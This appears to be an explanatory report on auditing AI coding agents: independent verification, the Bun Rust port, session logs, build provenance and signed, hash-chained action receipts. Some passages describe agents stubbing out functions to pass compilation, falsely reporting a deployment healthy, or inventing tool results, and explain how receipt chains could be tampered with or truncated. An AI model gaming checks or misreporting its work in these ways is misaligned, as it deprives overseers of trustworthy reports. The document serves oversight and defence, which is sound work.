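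A coding agent would fall into the strict group if nobody checked its code. Qualifying it would be very hard, because the same request can produce different code each time and the provider may replace the model within months. But if other checks cover all of its output, the checking tools need qualification instead of the agent.

These standards do not bind an online shop, but the same division of effort makes sense there. Although the shop cannot establish that a coding agent is reliable in general, it can establish that its test runner works, because the runner is a much smaller program and changes less often. The defect in Sion and April's runner shows why checking it is worthwhile. Before relying on its runner, the shop could give it some tests that should pass and some that should fail, written in each style its agents use.

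### Five classes of independence

Koch turns these ideas into a scale for agents' work.

| Class | Who does the checking | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| I0, self-check | The same agent in the same context | The agent runs the tests it wrote |
| I1, context-separated | An agent in a fresh context | A new session reviews the change without the earlier conversation |
| I2, role-separated | A separate verifier with protected requirements and tests | A verifying agent writes tests from the contract, and the builder cannot edit either |
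| I3, authority-separated | An authenticated party who cannot change the work, the policy or the criteria | An engineer from another team with read-only access |
| I4, organisationally independent | A separate qualified person, team or organisation | An outside payments auditor |

A second call to an AI model does not reach I3 or I4 just because it uses a new prompt or a different model. A team sets the minimum class for each critical claim separately. The shop might require I3 for the claim about duplicate charges and accept I0 for the wording of a confirmation email.

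The scale describes a checker's separation but not its skill. Both verifiers in Sion and April's experiment would probably count as I2, yet GPT-5.5 missed about three times as many faults as the fresh Claude session. An outside auditor who cannot read the code may satisfy I4 but never think of simultaneous retries. The class therefore works best as a minimum requirement, alongside some measure of what the checker can find.

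### Tests that are older than the work

Tests that existed before an agent started cannot reflect its misreading of the request, and the agent did not choose what they cover. They can still have gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 programs but failed about 50 of the researchers' 299 hidden tests. About half of the 299 came from the established suite. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject, and the established suite checked only valid ones.

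A much larger example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He wanted the new version to behave like the old one, but with fewer crashes and memory leaks.

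Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript. The suite did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so it could test both versions. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. The Linux run included 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. He confirmed that the tests were actually running, and reports that the agents did not skip or delete any.

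Two further agents, in separate contexts, reviewed the code for differences from the original. Sumner checked their work and read much of the code himself, but nobody claims that a person read all of it. When the builders were told to make the code compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then added a rule telling the reviewers to reject suspicious workarounds.

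By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. One came from a check that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but the Rust version runs it only in debug builds. That code included an update that a development server needed, so the bug appeared only in the released program. Another regression came from an agent leaving a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

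The 19 include only what the team found and attributed to the port. After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review, and automated testing with generated inputs led to about 15 further fixes. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of one week's changes, lists 36 patched security issues. Neither account separates faults that the port introduced from those it inherited. Later faults can also have other causes. Dylan (2026), in *Bun v1.4.2*, traces the two regressions named in the September update to the previous update.

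Real use added evidence that the test suite could not provide. Prisma, a database company, had run into memory leaks and a connection failure in the old version, and found that the new one handled the same situations correctly. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. The first stable release followed on 20 August (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

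Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, made the best objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why passing a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should justify accepting a million lines of new code. Sumner's own figures support him, since the new version fixed 128 reproducible bugs that the suite had missed in the old one.

The objection defeats a claim that the new code is free of bugs. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the port preserved Bun's behaviour, since a bug in both versions is consistent with that claim. Even then, the test suite was good evidence only for the behaviour it exercised, and it missed the 19 regressions.

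Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team tested the old version with generated inputs. Sumner writes that it had been doing so around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying in calls that it did no such testing. Dated records of the test runs would show which account is correct.

For the payment change, the shop's older tests are good evidence that ordinary payments still go through, provided the agent cannot edit them. They don't cover simultaneous retries, because nobody had thought of those when the tests were written. The guarantee about simultaneous retries needs new tests, and a separate verifier can use the contract to write them without first reading the agent's code.

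## What coding tools and build systems already record

Suppose a customer complains four months after the merge that the shop has charged her twice. The head of payments needs to know which version of the service was running, what the agent did when it changed the service, and who approved the result. Even without a receipt system, the shop has some records that could help, stored on developers' laptops, the code-hosting site and the build server. Many of them expire well within four months.

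### What an agent session leaves behind

Git history usually lasts longest. Each commit holds the changed lines, a date, a message and an author's name. The author line is plain text, so anyone can commit under any name. Someone with enough access can also rewrite the history, but the rewritten commits get new hashes, so anyone who kept the old ones will notice.

A session transcript has more detail, including the user's requests, the model's replies, and the commands and their results. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores it as an unencrypted file on the developer's machine, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The developer and any program with the developer's permissions can edit that file. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) describes similar files for Codex and an option that stops Codex from writing them.

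Both tools can also send records to a server that the company controls, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and traces. Records are safer there because the company can deny developers permission to edit them. But both tools leave the export off by default, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When a company turns it on, prompts stay redacted unless someone changes another setting.

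The exported events include each decision to allow or refuse a tool call, and whether it came from a person or from the configuration. If a developer using Claude Code in a terminal allows file edits for the rest of a session, only that first choice appears as the developer's. Claude Code attributes the later edits to configuration without recording which rule or permission applied, so an auditor could easily miss that the developer's one choice allowed them all.

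Hooks can fill some of the gaps. A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs at a fixed point, such as before each command, and it can block the action or write a record. Claude Code's standard telemetry records that a hook ran and whether it blocked anything, but not the text it produced, so the hook has to send that text somewhere. According to GitHub, some companies already use hooks to copy events from Copilot's command-line tool to their own logs. The shop could use a hook to send the result of every local test run, with the commit's hash, to a server the agent cannot edit.

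The build server's log is better evidence of test results than the agent's session records. Claude Code's optional record of command output, for example, leaves out any call that ends in an error. A separate event shows that the call failed and includes the error message if detailed logging is on.

### How long the records last

The table gives default settings from Anthropic, GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history*, and GitLab's *Sessions* and *Audit AI events*.

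| Record | Where it is and for how long | Who can remove or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | Developer's machine, 30 days | The developer |
| Copilot session in the cloud | GitHub | Users can archive it but not delete it |
| Copilot session on a developer's machine | That machine, usually with a copy on GitHub | The user can delete both copies |
| GitLab agent session | GitLab, 30 days after the last activity | The user can delete it earlier from the code editor |
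| GitLab's detailed AI audit events (beta) | Not stored until someone turns storage on | A group or project's owner or security manager, unless a parent group has locked the setting |

By the time the customer complains, a Claude Code transcript or GitLab session from the week of the merge would have been gone for about three months. Audit logs last longer but contain less. GitHub's audit log covers 180 days of agent activity on its website but leaves out the prompts that developers send from their own machines. GitLab's *Audit events* describes a general log, with no time limit, of events such as changes to a user's permissions.

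Companies can copy these records elsewhere before they expire. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a preview that lets large customers with centrally managed accounts stream full Copilot sessions to their own systems. These customers can also download sessions on request, but only from the past 48 hours, so they have to set up streaming before they know which sessions they will need.

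The products also differ in whom they record as the author of an agent's actions. Claude Code normally logs an agent's actions under the developer's name. GitLab's AI audit events usually name a service account as the author and put the person who started the session in a separate field. Someone searching for everything one engineer's agents did would need to search both fields.

### Marking what an agent wrote

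The simplest record of an agent's involvement is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by" followed by the agent's name. Copilot's cloud agent is listed as the commit's author, with the person who started the task as co-author, and the message links to the session log. Since April, the agent has also signed its commits. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

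*Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends Codex's trailer as an audit trail that needs no extra tools. This works only if everyone leaves the trailer on. A guide by VelvetShark explains how to remove Claude Code's own trailer from new commits so that they look entirely like the user's work. A commit without a trailer is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

A trailer also applies to the whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Agent Trace, an open format proposed by the maker of the code editor Cursor, marks ranges of lines instead. It can record whether a person, an AI or both wrote each range, which model was used, and where to find the conversation.

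Ordinary work on the code can erase any of these marks. Git attributes each line to the last commit that changed it, so an engineer who reindents the payment code will normally appear as its latest author. Line numbers change when someone inserts code above the marked lines. A hash of those lines helps a program find them after they move, but stops matching once someone edits them.

Many teams squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. The new commit has a different hash, so the agent's signature does not cover it, and whoever merges can edit or delete the trailers. A team could keep the original commits and list their hashes and session links in the new commit's message.

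### From source code to the released file

Customers use a program built from the source code, so the head of payments also has to connect the running file to a commit. Build provenance makes this connection. It usually takes the form of an in-toto statement, named after a project for securing the steps of software production. The statement has three parts: a subject, which gives the file's name and hash; a type, which shows what kind of statement it is; and the content. For the payment service, a simplified version might read:

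```
SUBJECT   payment-service.tar
          SHA-256: 9f2c41...
TYPE      SLSA build provenance
CONTENT   Source:   payments repository, commit 4b7e90...
          Recipe:   release workflow at the same commit
          Builder:  the hosted build platform
          Run:      1873
```

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that defines this kind of content and sets levels of protection against forgery.

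| SLSA build level | What it requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Anyone could have written or changed it |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs it | A malicious build step might interfere with the signing |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Someone could compromise the platform itself |

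A company could keep one long-lived signing key, but a thief could then sign anything with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system that GitHub also uses, avoids this by giving each build a new key:

1. The build platform gives the running job a token that identifies its repository, workflow and commit.
2. The job creates a pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to a certificate service.
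3. The service checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that workflow.
4. The job signs the statement and discards the secret key.
5. A trusted service records the time of signing, so that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires. For public projects, the record goes into a transparency log.

To check the result, the shop computes the running file's hash and compares it with the hash in the subject. It then verifies the signature and certificate, and confirms that the repository, workflow and builder are the ones it expects. Without this last check, the shop could accept a validly signed file from someone else's repository.

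Coding agents make the difference between levels 2 and 3 more important. GitHub's standard setup reaches level 2, and the project's workflow file defines the job that does the signing. An agent that can edit that file could make the job sign something that wasn't built from the declared source. To reach level 3 on GitHub, teams usually move the build into a shared workflow, which they should keep where the agent cannot change it.

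If the shop trusts the build platform, provenance shows which builder made this file from which source. It does not show whether the source is correct, who or what wrote it, or whether anyone understood it. The provenance would have been just as valid if the shop had released the agent's first version, which could charge twice for simultaneous retries. Koch therefore accepts a signed attestation as evidence of how a file was built, but not of human authority or of a requirement being met.

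*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 20 build and release platforms and found none that produced provenance by default. Six, including GitHub Actions and GitLab, offered it as an option.

Azarang also looked at 15 public projects that used attestation tools. Seven had releases on GitHub that an outsider could check, and in five of these the attestation matched the released file. Most of the other eight published only source code on their release pages and put the built files elsewhere, so an outsider could not check for a match there. The sample is small, and Azarang added the rule for leaving such projects ungraded after the first round of grading. The results still suggest that, as a precaution, the shop should store each attestation with the file it describes.

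### Inventories of models, tools and instructions

Build provenance normally lists the compiler and libraries but not the agent that wrote the source. Two standard formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have extensions for AI models, datasets and configurations. kBs-aibom, one tool that Koch reviews, generates such inventories from running systems and labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The labels are useful because a configuration file may name a model that the system never called.

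For a coding agent, the inventory should cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. Claude Code's telemetry provides much of this. It can record the active plugins and hooks, the model behind each request, and whether more than one model served a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). With an extra option enabled, it also exports a hash of the company's centrally managed settings, so an auditor can confirm that two machines ran under the same policy.

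A model's name is less reliable than a hash, because a provider can change which model the name refers to. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents in Azarang's survey, 16 recorded a fixed version number for most of an agent's configuration by default. None of the survey's 47 platforms produced by default a single hash covering the model, instructions, tools and other settings. The shop can hash its own instruction files, but it has to rely on the provider to say which model answered.

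The inventory matters more for the investigation than for the payment service's behaviour. If the shop discovers that one model often mishandles simultaneous requests, the inventory will help it find the other changes that model made. The service contains no AI model, so replacing the agent later will not change how the released version handles retries.

### How OpenAI uses its own logs

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company manages its own coding agents. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Administrators set rules that users cannot override, and an action outside the sandbox may need approval. A second AI agent gives some of these approvals and can allow low-risk actions without interrupting the user. An approval in the log therefore does not always mean that a person looked at the action.

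OpenAI uses ordinary security logs to see what happened, such as a changed file or an attempted connection, and Codex's logs to work out why. When a security tool reports something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls and results, the approvals and any relevant network decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected, an honest mistake or a real problem.

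Codex leaves prompt logging off by default, but OpenAI's example configuration turns it on. This makes sense because otherwise the log shows the prompt's length but not what the user asked for. However, prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data, so the logs need protection.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right or how many problems it misses. Its account is good evidence that a large developer can collect and use such logs, but weaker evidence that they show an agent's real reasons. The request and the approvals are facts about the session, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. The process is also designed to catch dangerous actions, so an agent that stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a faulty payment service might never trigger an alert.

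### Tracing a change and justifying it

With enough of these records, the head of payments could trace the change from her request to the session, the commit, the test run, the approval and the released file. Azarang distinguishes tracing a change from justifying its release, which means checking whether the evidence available at the time permitted it. In the case that prompted the study, a pipeline released an AI system even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records. None of the pipeline's own checks flagged the omission.

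Azarang proposes four conditions for a justified release. In each failure below, the shop could have complete records and still have released the payment service without justification.

| Condition | How the payment release could fail it |
|---|---|
| The released file is the one that the team tested | The build server rebuilt the file with a newer library after the tests |
| Everything else that affects its behaviour is also the same | The live database lacks the rule that rejects duplicate identifiers |
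| The evidence comes from this version | The test of simultaneous retries ran on the previous commit |
| An authorised person approved this version after seeing the evidence | The head of payments approved at 10:00, and the agent pushed another commit at 10:05 |

The second condition needs some judgement, because a test system and a live system are supposed to differ in some ways. Azarang therefore has teams list in advance which settings must match, such as the uniqueness rule, and which may vary, such as the database address.

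A program can check most of this by comparing hashes and times, and many of the records it needs already exist. By default, 13 of the 20 build and release platforms in the survey record who approved a deployment and when. But Azarang found none that checks whether the approval came after the evidence. Such a check would catch the commit pushed at 10:05, but not a badly designed test.

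## What an action receipt contains and how it is checked

Comparing hashes and times months after a merge is useful only if nobody could have changed them unnoticed in the meantime. Many records that coding tools keep, such as session transcripts, don't meet this condition. An action receipt is harder to change unnoticed because it carries a signature and usually a hash of the previous receipt.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies one receipt format in detail. The design assumes a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent and tools usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. When the agent asks to use a tool, the gateway checks the request against a policy and signs a receipt for the decision. The gateway, not the agent, holds the signing key.

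### The fields

If the agent asks to run the payment tests, the gateway could issue the receipt below. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

```
payload
  type                  protectmcp:decision
  issued_at             2026-08-03T10:02:41Z
  issuer_id             shop-gateway
  tool_name             run_tests
  decision              allow
  policy_digest         sha256:51ce
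  payload_digest        hash 7d20, size 148 bytes
  previousReceiptHash   sha256:a41f
signature
  alg                   EdDSA
  kid                   shop-gateway
  sig                   e09b
```

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of receipt, here a decision about a tool call |
| `issued_at` | The time on the gateway's own clock |
| `issuer_id` | Who issued the receipt, which must match the key's name in `kid` |
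| `tool_name` | The tool that the agent asked to use |
| `decision` | Allow, deny, limit the rate of calls, or wait for a person's approval |
| `policy_digest` | A hash of the rules that the gateway applied |
| `payload_digest` | A hash of data too large or too sensitive to include, here the test command |
| `previousReceiptHash` | A hash of the complete previous receipt |

Farley requires only the first five fields in a decision receipt, so a valid receipt may omit which policy applied and what the agent asked the tool to do. The shop should require the other three fields as well, because without them an auditor would learn little more than that the gateway once let the agent run some tests.

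People outside the shop can reproduce the policy hash only if they know exactly how it is calculated. The gateway hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. Joining the files and hashing the result would be ambiguous, since "ab" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "bc". If the shop publishes the policy files, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm which rules the receipt refers to.

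### Signing and linking

Receipts use JSON, a text format in which the same record can take many forms. A program treats `{"tool_name":"run_tests","decision":"allow"}` and `{"decision":"allow","tool_name":"run_tests"}` as equivalent, but their bytes differ, so their hashes and signatures do too. The issuer and the verifier therefore need one standard form. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the field names and removes unnecessary spaces. The gateway then works as follows:

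1. It fills in the payload, including the hash of the previous receipt.
2. It converts the payload to the standard form.
3. It signs the resulting bytes with its secret key. The default signature method, Ed25519, hashes the bytes as part of signing, so the gateway must not hash them separately first.
4. It attaches the signature to the payload.
5. It converts the whole receipt, signature included, to the standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash. The next receipt will contain this hash.

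If $p_i$ is the payload of receipt $i$, $s_i$ its signature and $C$ the conversion to standard form, then

$$s_i = \text{Sign}(C(p_i)), \qquad h_i = \text{SHA-256}(C(p_i, s_i)),$$

and the next payload, $p_{i+1}$, contains $h_i$.

Small ambiguities in these steps can make a genuine receipt fail verification. Version 01 of the draft gave two accounts of what the gateway signs. After Farley corrected this in version 02, an outside reviewer, Michael Msebenzi, built his own verifier and found that the draft also contradicted itself about which part of the receipt the signature covers. Two programs that followed different passages would have rejected each other's receipts.

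### The verifier's steps

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, describes a similar format and gives a procedure for checking a whole chain. Combined with Farley's rules, it gives an auditor's program these steps:

1. Read the receipts in order, and report any line that is not a proper receipt. Skipping it silently could hide an inserted or damaged entry.
2. Determine whether the receipt has a separate payload, as above, or uses an older layout that puts every field at the top level. The signature covers different bytes in each.
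3. Convert the signed part to the standard form.
4. Get the issuer's public key from a trusted source outside the receipt.
5. Check the signature with that key and the method named in the receipt.
6. Hash the complete previous receipt and compare the result with the link.
7. Recompute the policy hash from the policy files.
8. Compare the number of receipts and the last hash with a signed statement kept elsewhere. If there is no such statement, report only that the receipts are intact, not that the set is complete.

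Step 4 is easy to get wrong because some receipts include a public key for convenience. A forger can create a new key pair, sign a false receipt and include the matching public key, and the signature will pass if the auditor checks it against that key. The auditor could instead use a key saved when the shop first set up the gateway.

In step 7, the right policy to compare against depends on the purpose of the check. Farley tells verifiers to compare the policy hash with the policy currently in force, which makes sense when someone presents a receipt as a live permission. An auditor investigating a four-month-old merge needs the policy that applied then, so the organization has to keep old versions. The draft distinguishes between these two uses when it covers a receipt's age, but not when it covers policies. It suggests rejecting live permissions older than 24 hours and sets no age limit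 for historical records.

### Three receipts for the payment change

Suppose the agent edits the payment service, runs the tests and asks for a merge, and the gateway issues a decision receipt each time.

| Receipt | Tool | Hash of the tool's input | Link to previous receipt | Hash of this receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | `edit_file` | b81c | None | a41f |
| Test | `run_tests` | 7d20 | a41f | 3c9e |
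| Merge request | `request_merge` | 4f66 | 3c9e | d207 |

The test command, whose hash is 7d20, covered only retries that arrive one after another. Someone who wanted to pretend that the agent had also tested simultaneous retries could tamper with the chain in several ways.

| Interference | Signatures | Links | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the test receipt | The test receipt's signature fails | The merge request links to 3c9e, but the edited receipt's hash is 90b4 | The test receipt has changed since the gateway signed it |
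| Someone removes the test receipt | Both remaining signatures pass | The merge request links to 3c9e, but the edit receipt's hash is a41f | At least one receipt is missing between the two |
| Someone cuts off the merge request | Both remaining signatures pass | All match | The two receipts are intact, but there may have been more |
| The key holder changes the test receipt, then signs it and the merge request again | All pass | All match, with new hashes 58ad and e913 | Nothing is wrong, unless someone kept an old hash |

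The person who edited the test receipt cannot repair the chain without the secret key. Changing the merge request's link from 3c9e to 90b4 would make the links match, but the link is part of the signed payload, so the merge request's signature would fail.

Removing receipts from the end of the chain requires no key, and the latest receipt is often the one a dishonest operator would most like to hide. Descriptions of receipt systems sometimes omit this weakness. According to the page for Attest, a receipt protocol by the developer Otto Jongerius, the chain will break if anyone deletes a receipt. Sahu makes a similar claim in his abstract, although he correctly explains in his security section that nobody can detect a missing end from the receipts alone.

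To remedy this, the gateway can send a signed statement, such as "three receipts, last hash d207", to someone who can keep it out of the key holder's reach. The statement would expose both the missing merge request and the rewritten chain, whose last hash is e913. But it covers only the receipts that existed when the gateway signed it. If the gateway sends one every hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of receipts from the end unnoticed.

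### Permission, execution and correctness

All three receipts in the example record decisions. An "allow" receipt, in Farley's words, "records permission, not performance", so the test receipt does not show that the tests ran or that they passed. The agent might have lost its connection right after the gateway approved the call. The absence of a later receipt also does not show that the action didn't happen.

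To record what happened, the gateway needs to issue another receipt after the tool returns, with a link to the decision and a hash of the output. Farley recommends this, but none of the six receipt types he defines is for tool results, so users have to define their own type. Sahu instead puts the outcome in the same receipt, in a true-or-false field called `success`. This is simpler but ambiguous for tests, because a test command can finish normally and still report failed tests. The shop would need to record the number of failures separately.

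A gateway may also let an action through without checking any policy. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, adapts Farley's format for regulated companies and adds the value "observation" for this case. Without it, a system might record "allow" because no rule applied, and an auditor would wrongly assume that the system had checked the action against a rule.

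Even a receipt for a completed test run only ties a particular output to that run. The hash prevents anyone from substituting a different output later, but the receipt would be just as valid if the test were badly designed, for example if the simultaneous attempts never collided.

Explanations need even more caution. If an agent writes that it skipped the restart test because an older test covers the same case, a signature can show who signed that explanation and that its wording has not changed since, but not that the older test exists or that it was the agent's reason for skipping the restart test. Farley gives the same warning about a field in which agents label the steps of a task, since the signature protects the label from changes but does not make it accurate.

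His format has an optional `evidence` field for the grounds of a decision, such as "integrity: satisfied" from a security scanner. The gateway fills in this field, so naming the scanner there doesn't prove that the result came from it. The entry counts as independent support only if the scanner signed it and the verifier obtained the scanner's key separately and knows that the gateway's operator does not control that key. Otherwise the gateway could sign the statement itself and present it as the scanner's.

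A genuine statement from the scanner can still be attached to the wrong receipt, because its signature covers the result, the time and a reference to the scanned code, but nothing about the decision. If the reference is only "payment service", someone could attach last week's clean scan to today's merge request. The reference should include the hash of the scanned commit.

### A crash between the action and the receipt

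Suppose the gateway forwards the merge request and crashes before recording the result. If it writes receipts only after actions, the request may be waiting on the code-hosting site with no receipt in the chain. If it writes them only before actions, the chain may contain a receipt for a request that never arrived.

With the software for *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026), a crash during an action can still lose the receipt. The protocol appears to prevent this by creating a receipt marked "pending" before the action, but the software signs and stores it only after the action has finished.

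A safer gateway would store a signed decision receipt before forwarding the call and a result receipt afterwards. After a crash, a decision receipt with no matching result receipt would identify a call whose outcome is unknown. The gateway could then check whether the merge request exists on the code-hosting site and record the answer, marked as a later finding.

The agent should not try again until it has that answer. Running tests twice does little harm, but repeating a merge request could create a duplicate, as retrying a payment can.

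The gateway also needs a rule for when it cannot store a receipt. Blocking every action would stop all agents whenever storage fails. The shop could reasonably block merges and releases but let agents continue editing files on their own branches, where mistakes are easy to undo.

### What hashing hides

Receipts may go to auditors outside the company and remain in storage for years, so they should contain as little private data as possible. Farley forbids raw prompts, tool inputs and passwords in the payload. But his `payload_digest` field may include a preview, the first 256 characters of the data it covers. If that data is a customer's payment record, the preview could reveal a name and address, so the shop should omit the preview.

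A hash hides long, unpredictable data well, but it can fail to hide a short value that someone can guess. Suppose a receipt contains the hash of a 16-digit card number, and an attacker already knows the first six digits and the last four, which shops often keep. The six unknown digits have a million possible combinations, but only one in ten is valid because card numbers contain a check digit. A laptop can hash the remaining 100,000 in less than a second and find the match.

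Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this, because the attacker would have to guess the salt as well. Farley offers an optional mode that gives each protected field its own salt of at least 16 bytes. It also lets the shop reveal one field without the others. With four protected fields, it works like this:

1. The gateway hashes each field's name and value together with its salt.
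2. It hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the two new results together. The signed receipt contains this final hash.
3. To reveal one field, the shop gives the auditor the field's name, value and salt, the hash of its neighbour, and the combined hash of the other pair.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the final hash in the receipt.

This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the shop later has to erase a customer's details, it can delete the value and the salt and keep the receipt. The `payload_digest` field lacks this protection because it is a hash without a salt, so the shop should never use it for a card number on its own.

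The rest of the receipt stays readable. A series of calls to a tool named `refund_customer` would show how many refunds happened and when, even with every amount hidden. An auditor also needs the original data to use a hash, so somebody has to keep it. Gomes Marques requires companies to keep it for as long as they must keep the receipt, which moves much of the privacy problem to wherever the originals are stored.

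### Catching invented tool results

Receipts can also be useful within seconds of an action, to check what an agent tells its user. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system built for this. The software that runs the agent also carries out its tool calls and issues a receipt for each one. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names and prices.

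The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, for example as a direct tool result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. A separate program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. It can also flag a reference to a receipt that does not exist.

To test the system, Basu prepared 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He inserted an error into 1,200 of them, 200 for each of six error types, and left the other 600 correct.

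| Inserted error | Share that NabaOS caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors overall, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a classifier that looks for signs of error in the answer, caught 68% with 10% false alarms. However, the six types of error were equally common, so the figures in the table imply that NabaOS caught about 87% overall, not 91%, which is still well above the classifier's rate.

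The test probably overstates how well the method works. Several of the inserted errors correspond directly to fields in the receipt, such as the number of results, and real mistakes may be subtler. Checking for a missing receipt should catch every invented tool call, but the program missed 5.8% of them, perhaps because it could not always match a sentence to the call it referred to.

Basu's formula for signing receipts covers the hashes of the input and output but not the number of results or the key facts, although he states that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the recorded number of results from three to five, and the signature would still be valid. Including those fields in the signed data would fix this.

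NabaOS signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. HMAC is fast, but anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, so these receipts are better suited to a program checking its own agent than to an outside auditor.

A similar check would work well for some claims by coding agents. The test runner could record the commit, the number of tests and the number of failures, and a program could compare these with the agent's final report. The program would catch a claim that "all tests pass" when three had failed or no tests had run. It would need more detailed receipts to catch other false reports, such as that of the agent that called a service "deployed and healthy" after checking the old version. In that case, the receipt would have to record which version the health check had reached.

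### Competing formats

Several groups are developing receipts. Jongerius's main project, Agent Receipts, places a signing program between the agent and its tools, as he describes in *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares Agent Receipts with other systems, including Signet, which can also collect a signature from the service that receives the agent's request.

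| Format | What a receipt mainly records | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | A policy decision about a tool call | The link to the previous receipt is optional and covers its signature |
| Sahu | An attempted action and whether it succeeded | The link is compulsory and covers the exact bytes of the previous line |
| Gomes Marques | A decision in Farley's format, with more compulsory fields | The link covers only the previous payload, and each receipt needs an outside timestamp |
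| Agent Receipts | A tool call | It uses Verifiable Credentials, an existing web standard for signed statements |
| Signet | An agent's request and, optionally, the service's response | The agent and the service can each sign with their own key |

These differences can look like tampering. A verifier that follows Farley's rule for links would report a broken chain for unaltered receipts in the Gomes Marques format. Version 08 of that format documents the difference and specifies that verifiers switch rules according to the format. It also uses a different signature encoding from Farley's.

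Under Sahu's rule for links, the verifier hashes the previous receipt's line exactly as received, so it does not need to convert that receipt to a standard form first. But his format allows extra fields that the receipt's own signature does not cover. Only the link in the next receipt protects these fields, so anyone can change them unnoticed in the last receipt of a chain, which no link covers yet. If the shop used this format, it should put the commit's hash in the signed `params` field, which holds the details of the action.

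The formats by Farley, Sahu and Gomes Marques are individual Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it, and under its opening notice, it should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's page for version 02 of Farley's draft lists no publication stream and no intended status as a standard. Version 03 followed in August and expires on 2 March 2027. Sahu's draft expires on 17 February, and Dembowski's expired in October.

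Farley's appendix describes 11 implementations, but eight come from his own projects, ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta, so the count overstates how widely others have adopted the format. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts, an Amazon policy engine that does not produce them, and a public log that can store them.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) builds on an existing IETF design for publishing signed statements about software. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the wider system that receipts would belong to. Both are individual drafts, and the IETF may eventually settle on something else. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject, and the request was then still marked "Proposed".

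The shop can start issuing receipts before a standard exists, provided it can still read them later. With each batch, it should keep the format version, the public key and a working copy of the verifier. If it changes formats, it should keep the old receipts unchanged, since converting them would break their signatures.

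## Who signs the receipts and where they are kept

The gateway in the payment example belongs to the shop, so the shop holds the signing key and could rewrite the whole chain of receipts. This hardly matters to the head of payments, who wants to check the agent. But an outside auditor investigating the shop itself, for example because a bank has had to refund hundreds of duplicate charges, needs receipts that the shop could not have rewritten.

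### Four possible signers

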